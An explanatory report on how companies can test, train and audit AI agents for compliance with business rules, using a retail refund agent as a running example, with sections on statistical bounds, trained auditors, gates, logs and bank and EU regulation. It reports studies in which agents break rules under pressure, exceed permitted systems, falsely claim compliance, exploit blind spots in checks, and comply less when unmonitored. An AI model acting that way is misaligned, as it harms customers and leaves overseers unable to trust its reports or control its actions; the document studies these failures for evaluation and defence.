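A small test often misses a rare violation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs has a 59% chance of completing a 520-run test without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 runs.

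*n* should include only the runs in which the agent could have broken the rule. If 12 of 300 simulated customers ask for a large refund and the test finds no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate among large refund requests is still 22%.

Repeating the test until it shows no violations also makes the bound unreliable. An agent with a violation rate of 1% passes a 300-run test about 5% of the time. If the retailer retrains ten times without improving the agent and tests each version, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. The retailer should use one set of tests during development and save another for a single final test.

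### Similar tests, unusual customers and attackers

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. In practice, a tester might write 30 scenarios and reword each one ten times. If the agent handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so the 300 runs contain less information than they seem to. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of runs = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

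Here *m* is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 158 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur calls this an approximation and recommends calculating the reported bound with a statistical model of the clusters.

The test customers must also resemble the real ones. Suppose the agent always gives in when a customer threatens to dispute the charge, and one customer in 1,000 does so. Even if the retailer draws 300 test cases at random from its real traffic, there is a 74% chance that none includes such a threat. A separate test with threatening customers would reveal the problem immediately, but only if someone thinks to run it.

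Small changes in the agent's instructions can matter just as much. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose a printer toner supplier under a rule that purchases above $1,000 must come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much. When the instructions only stated the requirement, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When they also stated that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B complied every time in both cases. Pressure from managers and employees also caused many violations, so a company should test its agent with messages that its staff actually send. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, found that agents that learn to comply under monitoring may comply less without it.

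Someone trying to cheat the retailer will keep changing the request until one works, so a violation rate measured on ordinary customers is a poor guide to how likely that person is to succeed. Human testers can imitate such an attack, but Kaur counts all the messages in one attack as a single trial, even if there are a hundred, because each message depends on the reply to the one before.

One campaign can still provide strong evidence. Suppose it would get an unapproved refund from a bad agent 90% of the time and from an acceptable agent 10% of the time. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable agent as against a bad one (90% versus 10%). If the success rates were 90% and 85%, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail (15% versus 10%). The retailer can estimate the success rate against a bad agent by running the campaign on an agent known to break the rule,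 such as one trained on the task reward alone. The rate for an acceptable agent is harder to estimate, as Kaur acknowledges.

### Training a model to find violations

A company can also train a second model to look for violations. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained an auditor with 4 billion parameters to act as a customer of a flight-booking agent with 30 billion. The booking agent had 20 rules, covering matters such as prices, privacy and confirmation before a booking. The auditor saw only the agent's replies, as a customer would. During training, it received a reward for each violation it provoked, which a set of checks identified from the full record, including the tool calls. Repeated violations of the same rule earned a smaller reward and eventually none, which encouraged the auditor to look for violations of other rules.

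In one conversation, the auditor asked for a flight without naming a departure city. The agent correctly asked for the city in its reply, but it also called the search tool without one. That call broke a rule about tool use, and a tester who read only the reply would have missed it.

The trained auditor exposed violations of 12 rules, or 11 after Mishra and colleagues replaced the language-model checks with programs. The table is based on the programmed checks and 50 conversations per method.

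| Tester | Rules with at least one violation, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Scripted conversations | 1 |
| Untrained 30-billion-parameter model | 7 |
| The same model with examples | 9 |
| Trained 4-billion-parameter auditor | 11 |
| Scripts written with knowledge of what triggers each violation | 11 |
| Large model acting as a cooperative customer | 12 |

Training clearly made the small model a better auditor. But the cooperative customer still did slightly better, because it completed more bookings and so reached the stage where a rule about disclosing fare conditions applied. A company should probably start with realistic simulated customers and add a trained auditor afterwards.

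The trained auditor rarely got the agent to make a booking. In one evaluation, the agent made 461 searches and three bookings. The auditor repeatedly asked for seats for eight passengers, but the agent never tried to book them, so the test couldn't show whether it would respect the passenger limit. Reporting "no violations found" for this rule would be misleading.

The advantage was smaller on τ-bench. Training a 9-billion-parameter auditor raised the number of rules it found the agent breaking from two to three out of ten, although violations in 50 conversations rose from 13 to 29.

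### When one check is both teacher and examiner

If the retailer's compliance check overlooks store credit, the agent may learn in training to use it for unapproved refunds. A test that uses the same check will miss these refunds, whether it has 300 runs or 30,000, because the upper bound covers only violations that the check can detect. Yu's experiment had this weakness because it used a single gate.

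*PROBE* shows how training can exploit a faulty check. During training, a language model judged compliance with four of the 20 rules. Two of the researchers later labelled 208 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with only 39.6% of them. One of the four rules required the customer's explicit confirmation before a change. The violations that the judge reported for this rule rose from 133 to 302 during training with GRPO, but the programmed check confirmed none of them; the auditor had learned to cause false alarms. A customer-service agent trained with a judge has the opposite incentive because it benefits from violations that the judge misses.

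To remedy this, other people should write the final check from the written policy, without seeing the training check, and use different data where possible. At the retailer, the training check might use the agent's tool calls, while the final check compares the payment provider's records with the managers' approvals. The final check would then detect store credit if the accounts record it.

*ScopeBench* (2026) shows how much a single check can miss. It gives security-testing agents tasks that they can finish only by leaving the systems they have permission to test. A program checked each agent's final answer for a secret code that would prove the agent had crossed this boundary, and a separate judge read the full record of the run. Together they found violations in 558 runs, 331 of which the program had missed. In 46 of those, the agent had found the code but not submitted it, so a program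 that searched the whole record would have caught them. The other 285 depend on the judge's verdict, which may sometimes be wrong.

Neither check should rely on the agent's own account. In 12 of the 20 Gemma 4 26B violations that the judge examined in *Unfinished-Bench*, the model falsely reported that it had complied. Okamoto and colleagues found that in about 4% of more than 6,000 violations, the accompanying explanation never mentioned the rule, so searching the explanations for the rule's name would miss those violations.

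Two independent teams can still misread an ambiguous policy in the same way. The retailer should clarify any ambiguous rules with the finance department before either team starts, and have people review a sample of the conversations that passed both checks.

Another remedy is to leave some rules out of training and test the agent on them anyway. The retailer could put a rule about replacement goods in the agent's instructions but attach no penalty to it. The test would show whether the agent follows rules it has only read. Shen's release tasks similarly included rules about reports and approvals that the agent had never trained on. Shen also rewrote these tasks for warehouses, financial settlement, manufacturing and public services. In all four settings, the agent trained with the penalty finished a larger share of tasks without a violation than the task-trained agent did, by 12.5 to 50 percentage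 points. The wide range is a reason to test several settings.

### Matched cases and completed work

An agent that never issues refunds will pass any test that counts only unapproved refunds. The retailer can prevent this by testing the agent on pairs of cases with the same customer, lamp and $350 request, where only one case has a valid approval. The agent passes a pair only if it pays the approved refund and refuses the other. The table shows how four imaginary agents would do.

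| Agent | Pays with approval | Pays without approval | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Never pays | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pays half the time at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the rule | 100% | 0% | 100% |

*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) uses 300 matched pairs of safe and unsafe tasks to study agents that lack some of the evidence they need. To pass its strictest measure, an agent has to obtain the missing evidence and then act correctly in both versions of the task. The retailer could test this by leaving the approval out of the conversation, so that the agent has to look it up.

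Measuring only completed work would be just as misleading. In Shen's API tasks with the low limit, the task-trained agent reached the minimum goal in every attempt but broke the rule in three-quarters of them.

A company should also test ordinary requests that don't conflict with any rule. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) tested three models on harmless tasks after adding a set of safety rules to their instructions. The models' scores fell by an average of 5%, so the rules had not simply made them refuse everything.

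### Where the rule appears and how hard the agent is pushed

An agent that follows a rule in testing may break it in production if it learns of the rule in a different way. *Unfinished-Bench* tests this with 97 workplace scenarios, such as a payment that lacks a second signature. In one version the user states the rule, and in another the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to. The agent can't fully complete the task without breaking the rule, so the correct response is to stop and report.

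The researchers ran each version with and without pressure to continue. To apply pressure, they instructed the agent to finish the task and used an automatic message to restart it up to six times if it stopped early. The table shows the share of runs with a violation, averaged over 12 openly available models.

| | Rule in a document | Rule stated by the user |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to continue | 32.2% | 4.7% |
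| Pressure to continue | 43.6% | 8.5% |

When agents under pressure broke a document rule, the relevant text had already appeared on their screen in 98.3% of cases. The repeated messages were only part of the cause. In half of the cases where an agent broke the rule only under pressure, the initial instruction to finish was enough, and the agent did so before the first of these messages arrived.

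The averages combine very different results from individual models. For rules in documents, pressure raised the violation rate of gpt-oss-120b from 64.9% to 89.7%, but that of GLM 5.3 only from 0.5% to 1.0%. In a third version of each scenario, no rule forbade the action. GLM 5.3 took the action in 94.3% of those runs, so it wasn't simply inactive. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took it in only 63.9% of those runs and used no work tools in about a quarter of them. Some of its compliance in the other two versions may therefore have been a failure to do anything.

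These rates come from tasks designed to make the rule and the goal conflict, so they don't predict how often an agent would break rules in a normal week. But they show that a test with the refund limit in the user's message could greatly underestimate violations by an agent that has to find the limit in a handbook. In its tests, the retailer should put the rule where it will be in production and include any instruction to keep working that the agent will get there.

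### Violations in a simulated business

Testing one rule at a time can miss problems that appear when an agent has many duties. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each ran a simulated import and export business ten times, starting with $80,000. The agents had to buy stock, set prices, answer customers and obtain approvals before entering certain markets. Trading without a required approval led to a fine.

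| Model | Average fines per run | Money invested, as a share of starting capital |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,900 | 199% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $0 | 150% |
| GPT-5.5 | $0 | 135% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $25,000 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $39,650 | 58% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $51,750 | 31% |

MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations per run and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had none, and they invested heavily, so they didn't avoid fines by staying out of the market. Qwen 3.7 Max invested little and still broke many rules.

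Profit was a poor guide to compliance at the top of the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with the most money, an average of $188,488, despite its fines. The simulation deducts fines from the final balance, so a profitable agent can pay a few and still finish with a high balance. A company that ranked the agents by profit would choose Gemini 3.1 Pro over two models with no violations.

The clean results are also weak statistical evidence. With ten runs, the upper bound on the share of runs with a violation is 26%, and all ten used the same market conditions. Pan and colleagues report the fines as one measure among many. A firm that wanted to rely on the fines would need more runs in more varied markets.

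### What happens when a rule changes

If the finance department lowers the refund limit from $200 to $150, an engineer changes one number in the gate and reruns the boundary cases, which may take minutes. The new limit then applies to every refund call that goes through the gate.

It takes longer to find out how the stricter gate will affect the work. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a company can learn from existing logs before it changes a gate. If the new gate ends the conversation at the first forbidden call, the company can replay old conversations up to that point and decide how to value the interrupted ones. If the gate refuses the call and lets the agent try again, the old logs can't show what the agent would do next.

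Zhao and colleagues tested two gates of this second kind on an agent that typed commands into a sealed-off computer. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether either gate was acceptable. They then restored the saved state of the runs that each gate would have interrupted and let the agent continue from there. This led to the same decisions as a live test with half as many agent calls. The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the gate beforehand.

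How much work it takes to change a learned policy's limit depends on whether the agent gets the limit from its instructions or has learned it as a habit. Shen's agent got its allowance from the instructions and adjusted when the allowance changed, so a new number may not require retraining. It does require new tests, because the earlier runs without violations used the old limit. Conversations in Kang and colleagues' retail tests averaged 35 seconds without a filter. At that rate, 30,000 runs take about 290 hours of agent time, though they can run in parallel.

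If the agent doesn't adjust, the retailer has to retrain it with the new check. Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to refunds, as when Yu's agent stopped creating calendar events, so the retailer has to retest the other rules. Showing that the violation rate has fallen takes more runs than showing that it meets a fixed standard. By Kaur's calculation, a test needs about 3,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

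Similarly, if the retailer switches to a new underlying model, the gate's boundary tests remain valid, but the results for the old learned policy don't apply to the new one. Even with the gate in place, the retailer needs new runs to see how the new model responds when the gate refuses an action.

A gate also handles stricter rules better than looser ones. If the limit falls to $150, the gate can immediately block refunds above that amount, even if the agent keeps proposing them. If the limit rises to $300, the gate will allow a $250 refund, but an agent trained under the old limit may keep sending the customer to a manager.

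## What can an auditor reconstruct afterwards?

Suppose the retailer's agent refunded $350 for a broken lamp in March, and in June an auditor can't find a manager's approval for it. The auditor wants to know which rule applied, whether anything checked the refund against it, what the agent proposed, what the payment system executed, and who decided how strictly the agent had to comply. The answers depend on how the company enforced the rule. In the table, a record-only check is a program that logs a verdict on every refund call but never blocks one.

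| Question | Coded gate | Agent trained with a penalty | The same agent with a record-only check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule applied? | Named rule and version | The rules in its instructions and in the training check | Named rule and version |
| Did anything check this refund? | Yes, with a verdict | No, only refunds in training | Yes, with a verdict |
| What did the agent propose? | The call before the gate acted | The call in the tool log | The call in the tool log |
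| What did the system execute? | The payment record | The payment record | The payment record |
| Who set the trade-off? | Whoever approved the $200 limit | Whoever approved the reward and the release | Whoever approved the reward and the release |

### What a gate can record about one refund

A good log entry from the gate might contain "refund approval rule, version 4; order total $350; approval 118, for $400; verdict: allow". The auditor looks up approval 118 and finds that it belongs to another customer. The gate applied the right rule to the wrong approval, so an engineer can fix the lookup and search the log for other refunds with the same error.

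The log entry must include the facts the gate used. If it contains only "allow", the auditor has to consult the approvals table, which may have changed since March. If the gate can alter calls, the log must also record both the original call and the altered one. Otherwise, a $200 payment could mean the agent asked for $200, or asked for $350 and the gate reduced the amount.

Even a complete log entry explains only the filter's decision, not why the agent proposed the refund. An auditor can reconstruct less when the filter uses a language model, because running the model again on the same conversation might produce a different answer.

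### What a trained model leaves behind

Without a gate or a record-only check, the auditor has the conversation, the tool calls and the payment. If these show that the agent looked for an approval, found none and paid anyway, the auditor can tell that it broke the rule but not why.

The training records might show that the agent lost reward for 2,000 unapproved refunds, which would be evidence that the company tried to train the behaviour away. But an auditor can't use them to explain the lamp refund, because those penalties and every reward for finished work adjusted the same parameters. The agent's own explanation is also unreliable, since agents in the tests described earlier falsely reported that they had complied.

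The auditor can still run experiments if the company kept the exact model, its instructions and the tool results. Replaying the conversation 1,000 times from just before the refund might produce 30 unapproved payments, which suggests a violation rate of about 3% in this situation. The auditor can then change one detail at a time. If the agent pays in 950 of 1,000 replays after the auditor adds a valid approval, it clearly responds to approvals. If removing the customer's threat to dispute the charge cuts the unapproved payments from 30 to zero, the threat probably contributed.

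An auditor can use these replays to see what influences the agent, but not to identify a rule it applied in March. Replays are also impossible if the company rents the model and the provider has withdrawn the version it used then.

### An empty log proves very little

If training works and the agent never proposes an unapproved refund, a gate that logs only blocked calls will have an empty log. The log would also be empty if someone disconnected the gate or if a new refund tool bypassed it.

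The retailer can fix this by logging every check, including the ones that passed. It could then show that it checked 4,000 refunds in a quarter, 310 of them needed approval, and all 310 had it. An auditor can compare the 4,000 with the number of refunds the payment provider paid. If the provider paid 4,012, then 12 were never checked.

A company without a gate can get this evidence by running the same program in record-only mode. Microsoft's *Tutorial 15 — RL Training Governance* includes a suitable category, violations that trigger a warning without blocking the action. The unapproved refund would still go out, but the company would know immediately instead of in June.

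A check that uses only the records misses whatever a gate built from the same code would miss. It also misses disputes over refunds the agent never issued. If the agent wrongly turns away a customer whose refund a manager had approved, there is no refund call to check, so the auditor needs to read the conversation.

### Can a company relax a rule without anyone noticing?

The last question in the table, about who set the trade-off, is the hardest to answer for an agent trained with a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability, in addition to being hard to tune.

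A stated limit on violations, such as 1% of conversations, is a claim about the finished agent, so others can check it and object to it. Raising the limit to 5% visibly relaxes the rule. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the rule, but it can look like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must treat two groups equally. Its developers accept a small gap between the groups in exchange for accuracy, then report only the accuracy. Nobody has to announce that the requirement changed. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still measure the gap, but there would be no stated level to compare it with.

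Microsoft's software lets users tune the penalties without changing code, which its design record lists as an advantage. A change may therefore also bypass a company's usual code review. The tutorial suggests "lenient" settings for later training, once violations are rare. These cut the penalty from 100 to 50 for a critical violation and from 50 to 20 for a high-severity one.

Even after this change, the penalty of 20 far outweighs the gain from breaking a rule, because completing a task earns at most 1 point by default. But in the lamp example, lowering the penalty by just 0.2 can make breaking the rule earn more reward than following it. So an auditor can't judge the effect of a coefficient without knowing the rest of the reward.

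### Does version control solve the problem?

If a company stores every reward coefficient in a version-control system, along with the date, the reason and the approver, nobody can lower a penalty unnoticed.

This helps, but someone could relax the refund rule in several ways without changing the penalty. The table starts from the earlier lamp rewards, with a penalty of 0.5, and changes one thing at a time.

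| Change | Average reward, unapproved refund | Average reward, referral to a manager | Agent's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 | Referral |
| Lower the penalty to 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Refund |
| Raise the task reward for a refund from 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Refund |
| Lower the task reward for a referral from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Refund |
| Use a check that misses half of violations | 0.75 | 0.60 | Refund |

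Only the second row would appear in a history of penalty coefficients. A product team that wants faster refunds could make the third change, and an engineer who replaces a slow check with a quicker one could make the fifth. Both may be unaware that their change affects compliance. The retailer therefore has to version the whole reward and the check, and someone has to work out how each change affects the comparison.

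A stated limit avoids part of this problem, because 1% means the same thing whatever the task reward is. But the limit still depends on the check that counts violations. If an engineer changes the check so that it no longer counts split refunds, the measured violation rate may fall while the real one rises. Training may also fail to meet the limit, as it did for the car-driving model.

Documentation closes most of the gap if the company also sets a limit on the violation rate and tests every release against it. An auditor can then check whether each release met the limit, even though the agent was trained with a fixed penalty. But Ramirez and colleagues are then right on their main point, because the stated limit provides the accountability and the penalty coefficient becomes a technical setting. Their remaining objection to a fixed penalty is the effort of tuning it until the agent meets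 the limit.

### The records a reward-based design needs

The retailer should keep enough information to connect the agent that made the lamp refund with the decisions that shaped it. The next table compares that information with the fields Microsoft documents for its violation records and exported training logs.

| Record | What the retailer should keep | What Microsoft's records contain |
|---|---|---|
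| Company rule | Text, version, owner and dates in force | Name of the policy and a description of the violation |
| Compliance check | Code version, test results and known gaps | The verdict, but no version |
| Reward | Penalty table, task reward, bonuses and any floor | The penalty for each violation |
| Violation history | Rule, severity, time and the action itself | Policy name, severity, time and whether the action was blocked |
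| Approvals | Who accepted the rule, the reward and the release, and on what evidence | No field for an approver |

The toolkit is a good source for the violation history. It records violations of every severity and exports each policy check, tool call and control signal as an entry in a file. The entry for a policy check includes the agent's identifier, the policy's name, the result and whether there was a violation. The retailer could use these entries to see how often the agent tried to issue unapproved refunds early in training and whether the attempts became rarer.

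Some details would make an audit harder. The export cuts tool arguments off after 1,000 characters, so the end of a long email to a customer would be missing. The engineer can also switch off whole categories of entry, including policy checks. When the software modifies an action, the violation record has no separate fields for the original and the changed version.

The recorded penalties can also differ from the ones used in training. For a low-severity violation, the record shows a penalty of 1 by default, but the toolkit's training environment subtracts 10. An auditor who recalculated the environment's rewards from the records would get the wrong answer, so the company must also save each training run's settings.

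The retailer can fill most of these gaps itself. The toolkit lets users run their own function whenever a violation occurs, and that function could log the versions of the rule and the check. The approvals have to come from the company's ordinary procedures. Finance should approve the meaning of the rule and the acceptable violation rate, since a finance manager has little basis for choosing between a coefficient of 0.5 and one of 0.7.

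Microsoft also claims that the training log can be used to analyse afterwards what the agent learned, which is true only in a limited sense. The log shows which actions reduced the agent's reward and how its behaviour changed during training. An auditor would need tests, such as matched cases with and without an approval, to tell whether the agent learned the refund rule or simply learned to avoid refunds.

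### Reward Reports

The idea of documenting a reward for outsiders predates the current business agents. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard document for reinforcement learning systems, building on "model cards", which describe trained models, and "datasheets", which describe their training data.

The argument for a separate document is that many risks in reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task. With an ordinary prediction model, a reviewer can check the outputs for errors or unfairness. A reinforcement learning system may do what its reward encourages and still cause harm, because the reward was a poor description of what people wanted. One example is a video app whose reward is the time users spend watching. To find the problem, a reviewer has to examine the choice of reward, preferably before deployment.

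A Reward Report records the types of feedback the system uses, the performance measures its designers considered, why they thought the chosen states, actions and rewards were appropriate, and when they will revise the report. Gilbert and colleagues call it a "living document" because what happens after deployment may show that the original choices were wrong. They wanted third parties to be able to audit these choices and challenge them in court, and they recommended the reports for external oversight of safety-critical systems.

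For the retailer, such a report would explain why a referral to a manager earns 0.6 and a refund earns 1. It would also cover the choice of when the agent's score becomes final, which the penalty table leaves out. If scoring stops at the end of the conversation, the agent loses nothing when the payment provider reverses the refund a month later. The retailer could also use the report to commit to reviewing the reward whenever the violation rate exceeds a stated level.

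The auditor would find the answer to their question about the trade-off in a Reward Report. The report describes the system as a whole, so the auditor would still need the action log to find out what happened to the lamp customer.

### What US bank supervisors ask for

No supervisor examines the retailer's refund rule in this way, but a bank with a similar agent has to consider what its supervisors expect. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on April 17, replaced the main US guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, but supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

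The guidance covers neither the coded gate nor the language-model agent in a typical refund system. Its definition of a model excludes deterministic rule-based software, such as the gate. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, and therefore the agent, as too new and fast-changing. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

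A classical reinforcement learning model could still fall within the guidance, for example if it estimates which credit limit will be most profitable and a person makes the decision. Validating such a model includes documenting the main design choices, assumptions and judgments, which would include the size of a compliance penalty. The Federal Reserve also describes "effective challenge", in which independent experts criticise a model and have enough standing to get it changed. A bank could apply this to the penalty table, ideally with reviewers who don't report to the team that benefits from a higher task reward.

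The OCC addressed agents separately in a framework for its examiners on November 4, 2026. The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication, and notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. So a bank can't treat a refund agent as low-risk just because its rules are simple.

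Documentation and auditability make up one of the framework's 16 components. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (National Law Review, 2026) includes records sufficient to reconstruct significant actions among the controls examiners may consider. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (National Law Review, 2026) advises banks to keep the relevant inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. For the lamp refund, these records would show what happened and which version of the system was running. The list doesn't specifically mention the reward, but a bank could reasonably count a changed penalty as a system change.

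The framework also covers the reasons for a decision. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that one factor in the OCC's example of a risk rating is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies its legal duties, such as telling applicants why it refused them credit. A named rule and verdict can help provide that rationale, but a tendency to refuse certain applicants that an agent learned from thousands of penalties can't.

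Human reviewers may need the information, time and authority to reject an action, and a large volume of approvals can make their review meaningless. If one manager approves 400 refunds in an hour, the log will contain 400 valid approvals, even though the manager spent an average of only nine seconds on each. An auditor should therefore check how long the approvals took and what information the manager could see.

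The OCC framework creates no new requirements, and examiners are not supposed to expect banks to assess themselves against it. It doesn't favor gates over training, but many of its suggested controls work outside the learned policy, including narrow permissions, rate limits and kill switches. A bank that relied on a reward penalty alone would have none of these to show an examiner. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported in October that the three federal agencies were already asking banks whether they could track and audit their agents' decisions.

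### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding law, but its logging and oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, but not ordinary refund agents.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. In the lamp case, a log deleted after six months would have been available for the June audit but not for one in October. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, override its outputs and stop it.

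The Act doesn't require a coded gate or forbid reward penalties. But a penalty doesn't produce a run-time log or let anyone stop the agent, so a company that trains for compliance would have to add a log and a way to stop the agent. The Act also requires technical documentation that describes what the system is designed to optimise and the trade-offs its designers made to meet the Act's requirements. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, this would naturally include the reward and its penalties. Article 86 also gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

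The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so a company should confirm the date in the current consolidated text.
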